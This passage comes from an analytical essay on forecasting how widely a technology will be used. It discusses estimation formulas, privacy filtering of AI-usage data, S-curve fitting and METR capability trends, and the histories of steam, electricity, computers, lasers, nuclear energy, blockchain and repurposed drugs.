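In the threshold example, the same five sectors used the Narrow and Broad technologies at year 10. A million records of either technology could have included each of those sectors thousands of times and no sector only once. For both technologies, Good-Turing would then have given a zero chance of finding a new sector, and Chao's formula would have given a minimum of five sectors in total. Those estimates would have been correct for the technologies as they stood at year 10, but Broad later reached 40 sectors because the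 other 35 adopted it once it had improved.

Eriksson gives an extreme case in which prediction is hopeless even when nothing changes. All the animals live in one cave, so an expedition finds either none of them or all of them. A technology that crosses a threshold shared by many sectors is similar, because its uses in those sectors tend to appear together.

The formulas also assume that records are independent, but records often come in clumps. A company that automates its invoices may generate thousands of records of one use in a day. For butterfly sampling, Eriksson suggests treating each day's catch, rather than each butterfly, as the independent unit, and shows that the Good-Toulmin estimator still works as long as no single catch is too large. For a technology, the natural equivalent is to count users or firms.

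#### Catalogues and privacy rules

The largest records of AI use are further limited by how companies process the data. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) matched a million conversations with Anthropic's Claude to the tasks in O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of what each occupation does. The catalogue is fixed, and a recent version has 18,796 pairs of occupation and task, according to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), so no accumulation curve built on it can rise above that number. Anthropic has reported seeing over 3,000 distinct work tasks on Claude.ai.

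That ceiling matters because the catalogue is incomplete. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show entirely new tasks. When people use Claude for a task that no occupation had before, the classifier assigns it to the nearest existing task, so the new use enters the data as a repeat of an old one and flattens the curve. A fixed list is less of a problem for counting fields, since today's industries are known in advance.

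The privacy rules are a bigger problem because they delete every task that appeared only once or twice, which the formulas need. Handa and colleagues counted a task only if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. A later Anthropic measure requires at least 100 observations, or about 0.0025 percent of traffic. These rules also protect users and remove some classification errors.

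If the forecaster in the example dropped every use with fewer than 15 records, only 20 of the 60 uses would remain. Both f₁ and f₂ would be zero, so Good-Turing would give a zero chance of anything new, and Chao's formula would divide zero by zero. The data would look complete because the filter had removed the uses seen only once or twice, which are the evidence that others remain unseen. Anthropic (2026) found many fewer newly seen tasks in its February sample than in its previous one, but it used such a filter, so it is hard to know how much of the fall is real.

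A company could fix part of this by publishing how many tasks appeared once, twice and three times without naming them. Classification errors would still be a worry, because a wrong label often creates a task that appears once. If a classifier assigned 1 percent of the example's 1,000 records to random tasks in a catalogue of nearly 20,000, it would create about ten false singles. Without them, f₁ would be 10 instead of 20, and Chao's minimum would fall from 80 uses to 55.

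### Reading a ceiling off an S-curve

Forecasters more often plot adoption against time and fit an S-shaped curve to it. Growth starts slowly, speeds up, passes a turning point and levels off at a ceiling. If they could read the ceiling from the early part of the curve, they would have a forecast of scope without any need to list uses. The usual choice is the *logistic curve*, whose growth at any moment is

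k × (1 − y/L) × y

where y is the current level, k the initial growth rate and L the ceiling.

While y is small, the ceiling has almost no effect on growth. Suppose five fields use a technology. The middle term is 0.9 if the ceiling is 50 fields and 0.99 if it is 500, so growth differs by only 9 percent. The forecaster doesn't know k either, so a small error in the data or a slightly different k hides the difference.

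Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show that estimating a ceiling from early data is even harder if the curve isn't exactly logistic. They construct curves that grow exponentially until they reach half their ceiling and then slow down. Below that point, curves with different ceilings are identical, so even perfect data could not tell them apart. Something similar happens when early and late adopters are different kinds of people, because early data come only from the early adopters.

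The errors tend to be underestimates. Sandberg and colleagues find that early fits put the turning point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level, and they advise treating such a ceiling as a minimum. A July 2020 paper used this kind of model to predict 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times higher. *Forecasting* (2020) attributes part of the bias to fitting programs, which flatten the curve as early and as low as the data permit, and recommends choosing the fit with the highest ceiling.

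Forecasts for new products show the same bias. Marketing researchers often use the *Bass model*, in which some people adopt on their own initiative and others imitate them, up to a fixed market size. *Diffusion of Innovation In Competitive Markets* (2021) fitted it to global smartphone sales. The model matched past sales reasonably well but predicted saturation immediately after the last data point, although sales showed no sign of it. Letting the market size grow gave a better fit, but then the forecaster has to predict the market size as well.

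*Predicting future insurance markets* (2026) warns that Bass model estimates are unreliable early on, when there are few observations. Forecasters often borrow figures from similar products instead. This is circular when forecasting scope, because choosing electricity or the cotton gin as the similar product already assumes that the technology will have broad or narrow uses.

It helps to know the ceiling from another source. A disease can't infect more people than there are, and depth within a field can't exceed 100 percent. Scope is also limited, by the number of fields in the economy, but that limit is the same for electricity and the cotton gin, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

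AI capabilities are a recent case. METR, which tests AI models, measures how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and its S-curve put the turning point far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the 15 leading models in METR's data and got a turning point of 6 June 2025, already in the past. They presented this as a plausible alternative that showed how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not as a forecast of their own.

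A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the turning point, so the fit allowed only one more doubling after June 2025. METR (2026) then put Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, which is wide enough to fit many curves. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* describes four models that fit METR's measurements equally well but give very different forecasts. By late 2026, AI models were often finishing software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

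## How the uses of steam, electricity, computers and lasers accumulated

We can't yet score forecasts of AI's scope, because its uses are still growing. Steam power has risen and declined, electricity finished spreading through American factories decades ago, and people have had computers and lasers for more than sixty years. For each of these four, we can list what people used it for 10, 25 and 50 years after its introduction and ask what a sensible observer would have concluded at the time. All four became famous, so this exercise can show how early clustering misleads, but it is a poor test of whether early widening predicts broad scope.

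### Steam

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of a mine near Dudley Castle in England. For the next fifty years, steam engines did very little besides pump water out of mines, so an observer at any point in that period would have classed them as mining equipment.

The number of fields using steam power began to grow about seventy years after the steam engine was introduced, and it kept growing. In the 1780s James Watt's rotary engines began to turn machinery in cotton mills and breweries. Steamboats were carrying paying passengers by 1807, and the first public steam railway opened in 1825.

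The change came much later when measured by horsepower. Ristuccia and Solomou report in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* that Watt's engine and the high-pressure engines of the early nineteenth century were used mostly in mining for decades. In their view, steam could first reasonably be called general in the 1840s and 1850s, when engineers improved high-pressure engines further and introduced compounding, which uses the same steam more than once. Coal mining, cotton textiles and metal manufactures still had two thirds of all steam power in 1870. Nevertheless, steam, electricity and information technology are the only three technologies on all eleven lists of general-purpose technologies that Alexander Field compared.

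Steam fits poorly with the threshold account, which treats clustering as evidence of narrow scope only to the extent that the technology improves meanwhile. Newcomen's engine improved slowly, so the clustering of its uses in the first fifty years was weak evidence. But between about 1770 and 1820 engines became far more economical and compact, and most of the power was still in a few industries. Someone who applied the rule to horsepower in 1820 would have wrongly leaned towards "narrow", although a list of the fields using steam would have shown that it had spread to mills and boats.

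Steam's wide scope in American manufacturing did not last either. Jovanovic and Rousseau find that steam's share of horsepower rose and fell within 50 to 60 years, and that by about 1899 factories were giving up steam faster than they were adopting it.

### Electricity and the choice of a starting date

Electricity's first large use was the telegraph, which Samuel Morse demonstrated between Washington and Baltimore in 1844. Lighting came more than thirty years later. In 1878 Charles Brush introduced a reliable arc lamp, which suited streets but was unsafe indoors because it burned carbon electrodes. In 1879 Thomas Edison made an indoor lamp that lasted over 40 hours. The first American central power stations opened in Appleton, Wisconsin, and New York in 1882. Clocks, burglar alarms, stoves, mining equipment and factory motors followed. This chronology is from Lo and Sutthiphisal's *Knowledge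 Diffusion and Crossover Inventions* (2007), a draft of their 2010 study *Crossover Inventions and Knowledge Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*.

An observer would have seen electricity's uses cluster for a generation if counting from the first telegraph line in 1844, but spread rapidly if counting from the first power stations in 1882. Ten and 25 years after the telegraph line, electricity was a way of sending messages. Ten years after the power stations, it lit streets and homes, moved streetcars and had begun to drive machines.

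Nobody at the time could have known which starting date was right. An observer in 1855 had no reason to think of the telegraph as an early form of the factory motor. Jovanovic and Rousseau's starting date of 1894 comes twelve years after Edison's New York station, which shows how much the choice of date can vary.

### Who carried electricity into other trades

Lo and Sutthiphisal were mainly interested in what they call crossover inventions, which apply electricity in another industry. Examples include an electric razor, a brake that stops a textile machine, and a safety device for slaughtering animals. They searched the full text of American patents granted in 1890 and 1910 for the word "electric" and read all 3,375 documents it returned.

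| Kind of patent | 1890 | 1910 |
|---|---|---|
| Core electrical, such as generators, wiring and telegraphy | 639 | 598 |
| Lighting | 190 | 264 |
| Railways and streetcars | 186 | 134 |
| Welding and others | 127 | 63 |
| Crossover inventions in other industries | 374 | 800 |
| Total | 1,516 | 1,859 |

Crossover inventions grew from 25 to 43 percent of electrical patents over twenty years, while electrical patents fell from about 6 percent of all American patents to a little over 5 percent. A forecaster who tracked only that overall share would have seen the technology declining, even though inventors in other fields were finding twice as many ways to use it.

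Unlike most others, this measure could have been calculated in 1890, because it needs only the text of the patents, not decades of later citations. (Researchers who used citations have questioned whether electricity was a general-purpose technology at all.) But Lo and Sutthiphisal looked at only two years and one technology, so we don't know whether the crossover share also rose for technologies that ended up narrow in scope.

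They also found that crossover patents mostly did not come from the same places as core electrical patents, as they should have if the knowledge had spread by contact with electrical engineers. Massachusetts produced over 20 percent of core electrical patents in 1890 but only about 7 percent of crossover patents. In 1910, Pennsylvania produced slightly over 20 percent of core patents and 12 percent of crossover patents. Across the states, a share of the country's core electrical patents one percentage point higher went with a share of its crossover patents only about 0.2 points higher. A share of all patents one point higher went with a crossover share 1.1 points higher.

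The inventors' careers support the same conclusion. People whose first patent was electrical made only 13 percent of the crossover inventions in 1890 and 12 percent in 1910. Over half came from people whose first patent was a crossover. Byron Brooks, for example, taught mathematics, became a typewriter pioneer, and later applied electricity to typewriters. Among inventors whose schooling Lo and Sutthiphisal could trace, 29 percent of the 1890 group and 45 percent of the 1910 group had been to college, compared with under 10 percent of inventors in shoes and textiles. They could trace the schooling of only about four in ten inventors, and college graduates probably leave more records, so the true gap may be smaller.

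This means that a forecaster should have looked outside the electrical industry for electricity's future uses. Bresnahan's model relies on learning between trades, but that learning seems to have run mostly in one direction, with technically educated people in other trades learning about electricity on their own.

### Why factories took decades to benefit

The economic historian Paul David compared the dynamo with the computer in 1990 to explain why a technology can be widespread before it raises productivity. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, restate the argument with more data. For about thirty years before 1919, American manufacturing output grew less than 1 percent a year faster than the capital and labour that went into it. From 1919 to 1929, it grew over 5 percent a year faster.

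Electric power was expensive for most of the early period. Electrification accelerated only after 1914 to 1917, when regional utilities' rates fell substantially in real terms and central stations overtook factories' own generators. Political changes contributed as well as engineering, because the utilities largely escaped town regulation and could raise money for regional networks.

Factories also had buildings and machinery that still worked. Scrapping them did not pay, so owners added motors to what they had. In the *group drive* system, one motor turned a shaft that ran a cluster of machines. Textile mills at the turn of the century often replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the old shafts. The larger gains came from *unit drive*, in which each machine had its own motor. This allowed the new factory layouts and let managers shut down one department without stopping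 the whole plant. Firms switched in large numbers only when they built new plants in the investment boom of the 1920s.

The gains were then very broad. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups between the 1910s and the 1920s. Capital per unit of output, which had risen in all 17 groups that David and Wright examined for 1899 to 1909, fell in 15 of them during the 1920s. David and Wright credit changes in the labour market as well as electricity. Mass immigration from Europe ended, real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade before, and employers reorganised work to suit more expensive and more permanent staff.

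A count of industries using electric motors in 1900 would therefore have been a good guide to electricity's eventual scope but not to its benefits at the time, because it would have included the textile mill with its old shafts, where little had changed. A forecaster relying on productivity figures would have had to wait until the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations, for confirmation that electricity mattered.

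### Computers: a count made at the time

The US Army paid for ENIAC, unveiled in 1946, to calculate artillery tables. In their first years, computers mostly did scientific and military calculations. Businesses began using them to keep records during the 1950s.

Computers are unusual in that people kept a running count of their uses before anyone knew how widely they would be used. In January 1960, the American trade magazine *Computers and Automation* printed a list titled "Over 300 Areas of Application of Computers". The staff kept extending it, advertising over 700 areas in *The Computer Directory and Buyers' Guide, 1964*, over 800 in the 1965 edition, over 1,000 in the 1966 edition and over 1,200 in June 1967.

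The list quadrupled in seven and a half years and showed no sign of flattening, which supports the widening reading, but there are reasons to discount this growth. The staff chose the headings, so a longer list may partly reflect finer divisions or more diligent compiling. The magazine sold to the computer trade, which gave it a reason to favor large numbers. The list also counts uses, not fields. The number of machines was rising fast, and that alone would turn up more rare uses. Time's *The Brainy Breed*, from the early 1960s, put the number of computers that American industry had built at 15,500.

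The January 1960 issue also contains evidence that uses were clustered. Charles Phillips of the Defense Department reported that the department had about 225 general-purpose computers, not counting those in weapons systems. Most worked on business problems, and 85 percent of those had supply applications. Readers of the magazine could therefore have noted either the three hundred areas of application or the concentration of a very large customer's computers on supply work.

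Phillips's article also reports that the Defense Department's programming nearly always ran behind schedule and cost more than expected. Phillips estimated the bill for business programming at about $15 million in the 1959 financial year and $29 million the next. Programs written for one make of computer would not run on another, so in May 1959 about forty representatives of users, manufacturers and consultants met at the Pentagon to plan a common language for business problems, which became COBOL. Under the feedback model, this is an early sign of wide scope, because customers in different sectors were paying for an improvement that would make computers cheaper for everyone else to adopt. It seems to me better evidence than the number 300, and it was available to readers of the same issue.

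### Electricity and computing by sector

A list of a technology's uses doesn't show how heavily each industry relied on it. Jovanovic and Rousseau measured this reliance by electricity's share of horsepower in 15 manufacturing sectors from 1889 to 1954, and by the share of computers and software in the capital stock of 62 sectors from 1960 to 2001.

Electricity reached every manufacturing sector at roughly the same time. Printing led at first, and the gap between leading and lagging sectors was widest around 1919, after which the lagging sectors partly caught up. Electricity's share in manufacturing as a whole was already just over 50 percent in 1919. Computing spread less evenly. By 1975, six of the 62 sectors had computing shares above 5 percent, while some did not adopt it substantially until after 1985.

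The two shares don't measure the same thing, because electricity can supply nearly all of a factory's power, but computers can never be nearly all of its capital, which includes the building. Comparing the order in which sectors adopted each technology is safer. The table gives the rank correlation between the first year's ordering of sectors and later orderings, where 1 means the order stayed the same and 0 means the first order doesn't help predict the later one.

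| Years after the first reading | Electricity (from 1889) | Computing (from 1961) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Jovanovic and Rousseau describe computing's ordering of sectors as the more stable of the two, but on these figures it is slightly less stable. In either case, an observer could have used the earliest data to guess which sectors would rely on the technology most, but not how high the average share would go, because the order of sectors can stay the same whether that average ends at 8 percent or 80.

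Computers spread through the economy more slowly than electricity did, even though their price fell much faster. Relative to consumer prices, electricity and motor vehicles became about ten times cheaper over the twentieth century, while computers became about ten thousand times cheaper in the four decades after 1960. Quality per unit of price therefore can't be the only thing that determines how fast a technology spreads. One explanation is that people had to learn how to use computers, and learning gets easier more slowly than chips get cheaper. Another, which Jovanovic and Rousseau favour, is that a buyer who expects next year's machine to be far cheaper has good reason to wait. Under either explanation, a rapidly improving technology can appear to stall for longer than a forecaster would expect.

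### Lasers

Theodore Maiman operated the first laser in 1960, when it had no settled use, and one of his assistants joked that it was a solution looking for a problem. According to Rosenberg, Bell Laboratories' patent lawyers had at first declined to patent the idea because light waves had never mattered to the telephone business. Carrying telephone calls through fibre-optic cables later became one of the laser's most important uses.

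Uses of the laser appeared quickly and in unrelated fields. Doctors were treating eyes with lasers within two years of the first one, and manufacturers were drilling holes in diamonds with them by the mid-1960s. Supermarket scanners arrived in 1974, telephone traffic over optical fibre in 1977 and compact discs in 1982. The laser had many small uses and no dominant one, unlike steam, which had one large use for fifty years.

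In 1970, lasers were used in laboratories, hospitals and workshops, but only a little in each. An observer who looked at the widening range of fields would have expected the laser to have wide scope. An observer could also have reasonably called it a specialist instrument that people in many fields wanted in small numbers.

Economists disagree about whether lasers are a general-purpose technology. Lipsey, Bekar and Carlaw include them in their list of such technologies. David and Wright worry that lists like this are growing too long, and suggest that some entries would fit better as branches of deeper breakthroughs. Because of this disagreement, a 1970 forecast that lasers would become general-purpose still couldn't be judged right or wrong.

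### What an observer would have seen at 10, 25 and 50 years

| Technology and starting date | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, 1712 | Mine pumps | Mine pumps | Almost only mine pumps |
| Electricity, from the telegraph in 1844 | Telegraph | Telegraph | Telegraph, lighting, streetcars, first factory motors |
| Electricity, from power stations in 1882 | Lighting, streetcars, inventions in many trades | Motors spreading through all of manufacturing | Most factory power, and adoption levelling off |
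| Computers, 1946 | Science, defence, some business records | Over 1,200 listed uses, but light use in most sectors | Wide use, still rising |
| Lasers, 1960 | Research, eye surgery, drilling | Telephones, music, shops, printing | Wide use, mostly inside other products |

The clustering reading would have failed for steam at all three dates and for the telegraph version of electricity at the first two. The widening reading would have worked well in every other case, but that was to be expected because the cases are all famous technologies.

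The wait for a second major field also gets shorter down the table. It was about seventy years for steam, thirty-four from the telegraph to the arc lamp, roughly a decade for computers and less than that for lasers. Four cases with debatable starting dates can't establish a trend. If the trend is real, Lo and Sutthiphisal's evidence suggests it happened because by 1960 many more people in other trades had enough technical education to borrow a new technology. Ten years of clustered uses would then be stronger evidence of narrow scope for a new technology today than it was for steam in 1722.

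### A larger sample: 1,286 recent technologies

Histories of famous technologies can't give a typical rate of spread. *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to giving one, using a rule instead of reputation to pick technologies.

They began with about three million American patents from applications filed between 1976 and 2014, and extracted every two-word phrase that appeared at least twice in a patent. They removed phrases already in general use before 1970, which left 1.5 million, and kept the 36,563 that appeared in heavily cited patents. To separate technologies from phrases such as "performance metrics", they looked for Wikipedia pages with section headings typical of technologies, such as "applications" or "types". Finally, they kept phrases that had a burst of patenting after 1976, and called the start of that burst the technology's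 emergence year. They ended up with 1,899 phrases for 1,286 technologies, including machine learning, hybrid cars and smartphones.

They then searched online job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 and found 51 million that mentioned at least one of these technologies. Transcripts of listed companies' calls with investors showed which technologies managers talked about most.

For each technology, Kalyani and colleagues compared each of 917 urban areas' share of the technology's job advertisements with that area's share of all job advertisements. Their measure of unevenness is zero when the technology's jobs are spread across the country in the same way as other jobs. The measure fell by about 1.85 percent of its initial value a year, which implies roughly 54 years to complete dispersal if the decline continues in a straight line well beyond the data. A comparison between older and newer technologies,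 restricted to the most prominent ones, gives 82 years.

The jobs also become less specialised. In the year a technology emerges, about 57 percent of the jobs that mention it require a college degree. That share falls by around 0.23 percentage points a year, to about 50 percent after thirty years, still far above the workforce average of 30 percent. Low-skill jobs spread across the country about 41 percent faster than high-skill ones, largely because work that uses a technology moves away while its research and production stay where they began.

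These main results are about places and skills. A technology could reach every city in the country and still have only one use, like the supermarket scanner. But Kalyani and colleagues also applied the same measure to industries and occupations, which is closer to measuring breadth of use, and found a large contrast.

| Jobs spread across | Fall in unevenness per year |
|---|---|
| Places | 1.8% |
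| Firms | 1.6% |
| Occupations | 0.7% |
| Industries | 0.4% |

The figure for industries is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the typical technology in this sample kept spreading to new employers in new cities while its mix of industries barely changed. This is the closest available evidence to a base rate for widening, and it supports forecasting that a technology will stay in roughly the same industries.

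The evidence from job advertisements has several limitations. Only 41 percent of the advertisements have industry codes. Employers stop naming a technology once everybody uses it, so the most widespread technologies may drop out of the data. An average over 1,286 technologies is also weak evidence about the rare broad one, which is the case a forecaster cares about. Finally, the sample consists of technologies that had already been heavily cited. Someone repeating the exercise in real time could read the advertisements as they appeared, but would have to choose the technologies without those citations.

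### Wide use without a general gain

Ristuccia and Solomou tested whether electricity's wide range of uses brought the productivity surge that theory predicts. They compiled figures on electricity use per worker in manufacturing for the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan before the Second World War, and compared them with the growth of output per worker.

The four followers electrified along similar paths, about fifteen years behind the Americans, but their productivity growth differed. American growth surged in the 1920s. British and Japanese growth picked up more gradually between the wars. French growth sped up in the 1920s and then stagnated. German growth was 2.1 percent a year before the First World War and 2.8 percent from 1925 to 1938, but the interwar figures varied so much that the difference is not statistically significant.

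According to Britain's industrial census, electricity use grew faster than employment in all but 11 of 108 industries between 1930 and 1935, so its spread was nearly universal. Yet the correlation between growth in electricity per worker and growth in output per worker was only 0.22, so differences in electrification account for about 5 percent of the variation in productivity growth between industries.

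That result is weaker evidence against David than it looks. He expects the benefits to arrive after firms rebuild their factories, so they are unlikely to appear in a five-year window during a depression. British firms in 1930 may also have been at the stage American firms had reached in 1910. The comparison between countries is harder to dismiss because it covers decades, although it too stops in the 1930s.

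Ristuccia and Solomou also disagree with David and Wright about how far Britain had electrified. David and Wright hold that by the end of the 1930s electric power had spread about as far through British manufacturing as through American. Ristuccia and Solomou find that American workers used about three times as much electricity as European ones for most of the period, partly because British manufacturers paid around 50 percent more for it. They suggest that both can be right, because electricity had reached almost every British industry but each worker had much less of it.

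## Technologies that stayed narrow, and the problem of choosing cases afterwards

Steam, electricity, computers and lasers all found wide use, so their histories can't show how often promising technologies fail to spread. Nuclear energy and blockchain are useful comparisons because people expected both to reach many fields, but most of the announced uses failed.

### Nuclear energy

In the 1950s and 1960s, governments and companies planned to use nuclear energy to generate electricity, power aircraft and merchant ships, dig canals, treat patients and inspect factory products, and engineers tried all of these uses.

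| Planned use | First tried | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Power stations | 1954 | Kept, with about 9 percent of the world's electricity today, down from about 17 percent in the mid-1990s |
| Aircraft | Mid-1950s | Dropped in 1961 |
| Merchant ships | 1962 | Mostly dropped in the 1970s, though Russia still runs nuclear icebreakers |
| Excavation and mining by explosion | 1961 | Dropped in the 1970s |
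| Medical scans and treatment | 1940s | Kept, with tens of millions of procedures a year |
| Industrial gauges, X-ray-style inspection, sterilisation | 1950s | Kept, mostly on a small scale |

A reactor needs thick shielding to protect the people near it, and a small reactor needs nearly as much as a larger one. The weight hardly matters in a power station, but it was a severe problem in an aeroplane. The American nuclear aircraft programme, which aimed mainly to build a long-range bomber, flew a running reactor on a test aircraft but never connected it to the engines. President Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961, by which time missiles could do much of the bomber's job.

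The American nuclear-powered merchant ship *Savannah* worked well but cost more to run than an oil-burning ship. It needed a specially trained crew and permission to enter each foreign port. Only a handful of such ships existed, so operators could not spread these costs over a large fleet.

The longest list of proposed uses came from Project Plowshare, an American programme to find peaceful uses for nuclear explosives. Edward Teller directed the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, which led the project. By the end of 1958, according to the Nevada National Security Site (2023), he had proposed harbours in Alaska, a canal across the Alaskan peninsula, a channel through a Pacific reef, oil extraction from tar sands and shale, artificial aquifers, and mining. Speakers presented 48 papers at a symposium the next May. One described using 651 nuclear devices to dig a 59-mile canal, according to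 ENR's *Project Plowshare*.

The Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program* reports 27 nuclear tests between December 1961 and May 1973. According to *Summary of U. S. PNE experience*, they covered only two of the proposed uses, excavation and fracturing rock to release natural gas. Nobody showed that large-scale excavation was practical. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program* reports that a gas test called Gasbuggy raised production to between six and eight times its earlier rate, but the gas was of poor quality. Environmental worries and public opposition grew, and the government formally ended the programme in 1977.

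The Nevada site's list of the 1958 plans does not include releasing natural gas, but the Department of Energy considers this the most promising use the programme found. Technologies that fail can therefore have unplanned uses too, so such uses are weaker evidence of wide scope than the history of radio suggests.

Whether nuclear energy is narrow depends on what the name covers. Hospitals, oil companies, factories and archaeologists use radioactive materials, many of which come from reactors, but each needs only small amounts. An analyst who counts both these materials and reactors finds many fields with little activity in most of them, much like the laser in 1970. An analyst who counts only reactors finds electricity, naval ships, icebreakers and research. Nuclear electricity reaches every industry on the grid, but customers can't tell it from electricity made with coal, so it gives them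 no reason to make complementary inventions.

### Blockchain

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, so that no single organisation has to control it. It came into use in 2009 with the digital currency Bitcoin. Between about 2015 and 2019, companies and governments announced plans to use it for share trading, shipping, food safety, land registers, voting, medical records, proof of identity and much else.

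| Announced use | Prominent example | Position by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Settling share trades | Australia's stock exchange, 2017 | Dropped in 2022, with about A$250 million written off |
| Shipping documents | TradeLens, from Maersk and IBM, 2018 | Closed in 2023 |
| Trade finance | we.trade, from a group of European banks, 2017 | Insolvent in 2022 |
| Voting | West Virginia's trial for voters overseas, 2018 | Dropped in 2020 after researchers found security flaws |
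| A global currency for consumers | Facebook's Libra, 2019 | Abandoned in 2022 |
| Holding and trading digital currencies | Bitcoin, 2009 | Active |
| Digital tokens worth one dollar each (stablecoins) | Tether, 2014 | Active, with over $300 billion in circulation |
| Digital shares in funds that hold government debt | Small trials | Active and growing |

The uses in the table that were still active in 2025 are all in finance. A blockchain has an advantage there because the record can be the asset. Whoever the Bitcoin record lists as the owner of a coin owns it, but a record that a crate of lettuce left a farm on Tuesday is only as reliable as the person who typed it in. Where companies already trust someone to keep the records, an ordinary database is usually cheaper.

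TradeLens needed shipping lines, ports and customs offices to join before it was very useful to any of them. Maersk and IBM closed it because too few joined.

Stablecoins were a tiny use of blockchain in 2015 and one of its largest in 2025, so the technology gained a major use without entering a new field.

### Was there a sign at the time?

In 2018 a forecaster could have counted the fields in which someone had announced a blockchain project, or only those in which people routinely paid to use one. The first count would have come to ten or more, while nearly all the paying customers were in finance. The second count would have given the better forecast without relying on hindsight.

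Counting announced uses produces false alarms, but the stricter count, which includes only successful uses, misses technologies that start slowly. It would have made electricity look narrow in 1855, when telegraphy was its only large use.

Abandoned uses are also a poor guide to scope, because technologies that later spread widely lose some uses early on. American makers built more electric cars than petrol cars in 1900 and had almost stopped building them by the 1930s. Steam coaches carried passengers on English roads in the 1830s and soon disappeared. A forecaster who treated these failures as signs of narrow scope would have lowered their estimates for steam and electricity just as other industries were adopting them.

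Three other differences between electricity and the narrower cases were visible early. One is who proposed the uses. Lo and Sutthiphisal found that people outside the electrical industry made most of the inventions that took electricity into other trades, whereas Teller's list came from the people who built the explosives. But outsiders were also interested in Plowshare. ENR reports that the Santa Fe Railway approached the government about excavating a route for a railway and a highway.

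Technologies also differ in how much a trial costs. A factory owner could try one electric motor on one machine, while nobody could try nuclear excavation without a government. Cheap trials should help people find more uses, but most blockchain trials led nowhere, even though they were also fairly cheap.

One possible difference between technologies that spread widely and those that stayed narrow is whether an adopter benefits before others join. An electric motor is useful to the first factory that installs one, whereas the shipping platform TradeLens was of little use unless most of the industry joined. The telephone also depended on others joining, but it became nearly universal.

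Each of these signs fits some cases but fails in another. They are also easy to find once the outcome is known, and a different pair of disappointing technologies might have suggested different signs.

### The missing false alarms

Most histories of technology cover technologies that turned out to matter, so they can't be used to estimate the *false-alarm rate*, the share of technologies that stayed narrow despite showing the supposed sign of wide scope.

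In the invented example near the start, 5 of 100 technologies become broad, and 4 of those 5 show a certain signal. A good set of histories could establish the 4 out of 5. The table shows how much the forecast then depends on how many of the other 95 also show the signal, which the histories leave out.

| Narrow technologies with the signal, out of 95 | Chance that a technology with the signal becomes broad |
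|---|---|
| 2 | 67% |
| 19 | 17% |
| 57 | 7% |

Adding nuclear energy and blockchain to the cases isn't enough to measure the false-alarm rate. Both are on record because they attracted a lot of attention and then disappointed many people. A technology with one modest use that nobody expected to go further leaves hardly any history. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires an early test that includes technologies like these.

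### Medicines as a fuller record

Medicines come close to meeting that condition. A regulator approves each new drug for a stated disease on a known date, and databases record later uses whether or not the drug sells well. Here a use is a disease the drug treats, and a field is a broad class of disease, such as cancers or infections.

Later uses can be very different from the original one. Doctors first used alpha blockers for high blood pressure, and it took another twenty years to establish that the same drugs relieve an enlarged prostate. Researchers traced 143 later uses to the articles that first reported them and surveyed the articles' authors. They found that doctors had discovered 82 of these uses (57 percent) through their own practice, independently of company or university research.

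In 1998 Annetine Gelijns, Nathan Rosenberg and Alan Moskowitz examined the 20 best-selling drugs in the United States in 1993. By 1995, 40 percent of the drugs' revenue came from uses other than their original ones. To check whether the same held in Britain, Pritchard (2001), in *Capturing the Unexpected Benefits of Medical Research*, sent a questionnaire to the makers of the 50 leading branded products. Replies covered 40 products, and Pritchard compared them with data on what doctors prescribed each drug for. Excluding prescriptions with no clear purpose, later or unlicensed uses made up 25 percent of prescriptions by value. Of the 40 products, 19 had no later use at all.

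Much of the gap between 40 and 25 percent comes from the choice of drugs. Eight of the British products were also on the American list, and the British figure for those eight was 56 percent. Only one of the eight had no later use, compared with 18 of the other 32. A drug with many uses sells more, so a list of best-sellers is partly a list of drugs that gained many uses. The eight had probably also been on sale longer, which gave people more time to find uses for them.

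#### Starting from approval

Andriani, Ali and Mastrogiorgio, in *Measuring exaptation and its impact on innovation, search and problem-solving*, avoided this problem by selecting drugs by approval date. They took all 83 drugs with new active ingredients that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 1998 to 2000, apart from two that companies withdrew for safety reasons. They looked up all of each drug's uses in a commercial database that includes unapproved uses, and left out those it rated ineffective.

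The 83 drugs had 151 uses at launch and had gained another 430 by 2013. Andriani and colleagues judged that 179 of the new uses, or 42 percent, were exaptations, meaning they differed in kind from the drug's original purpose. To avoid hindsight, they searched earlier publications and reclassified 26 uses that someone had written about before the drug reached the market.

The later uses were unevenly spread. The average drug had 2.2 exaptations, but 46 of the 83 had none, and one drug had 45, a quarter of the total. The most extreme case in the sample was thalidomide, which a German company introduced as a sedative in the 1950s and withdrew after it caused severe birth defects. In 1964 a doctor gave it to a leprosy patient to help with sleep, and a painful complication of the disease cleared up. It later proved useful against a blood cancer and several conditions linked to AIDS. A count of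 its uses in 1962 would not have suggested these later ones.

Most drugs settled much sooner. Andriani and colleagues counted the later uses of drugs approved in 1998 and found only 20 percent more in 2013 than in 2003. After five years, the database therefore already held about five sixths of the later uses it held in 2013. This is good evidence that early counts are informative for a group of drugs, though it doesn't show that they are a good guide for any one drug.

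#### How the definition changes the answer

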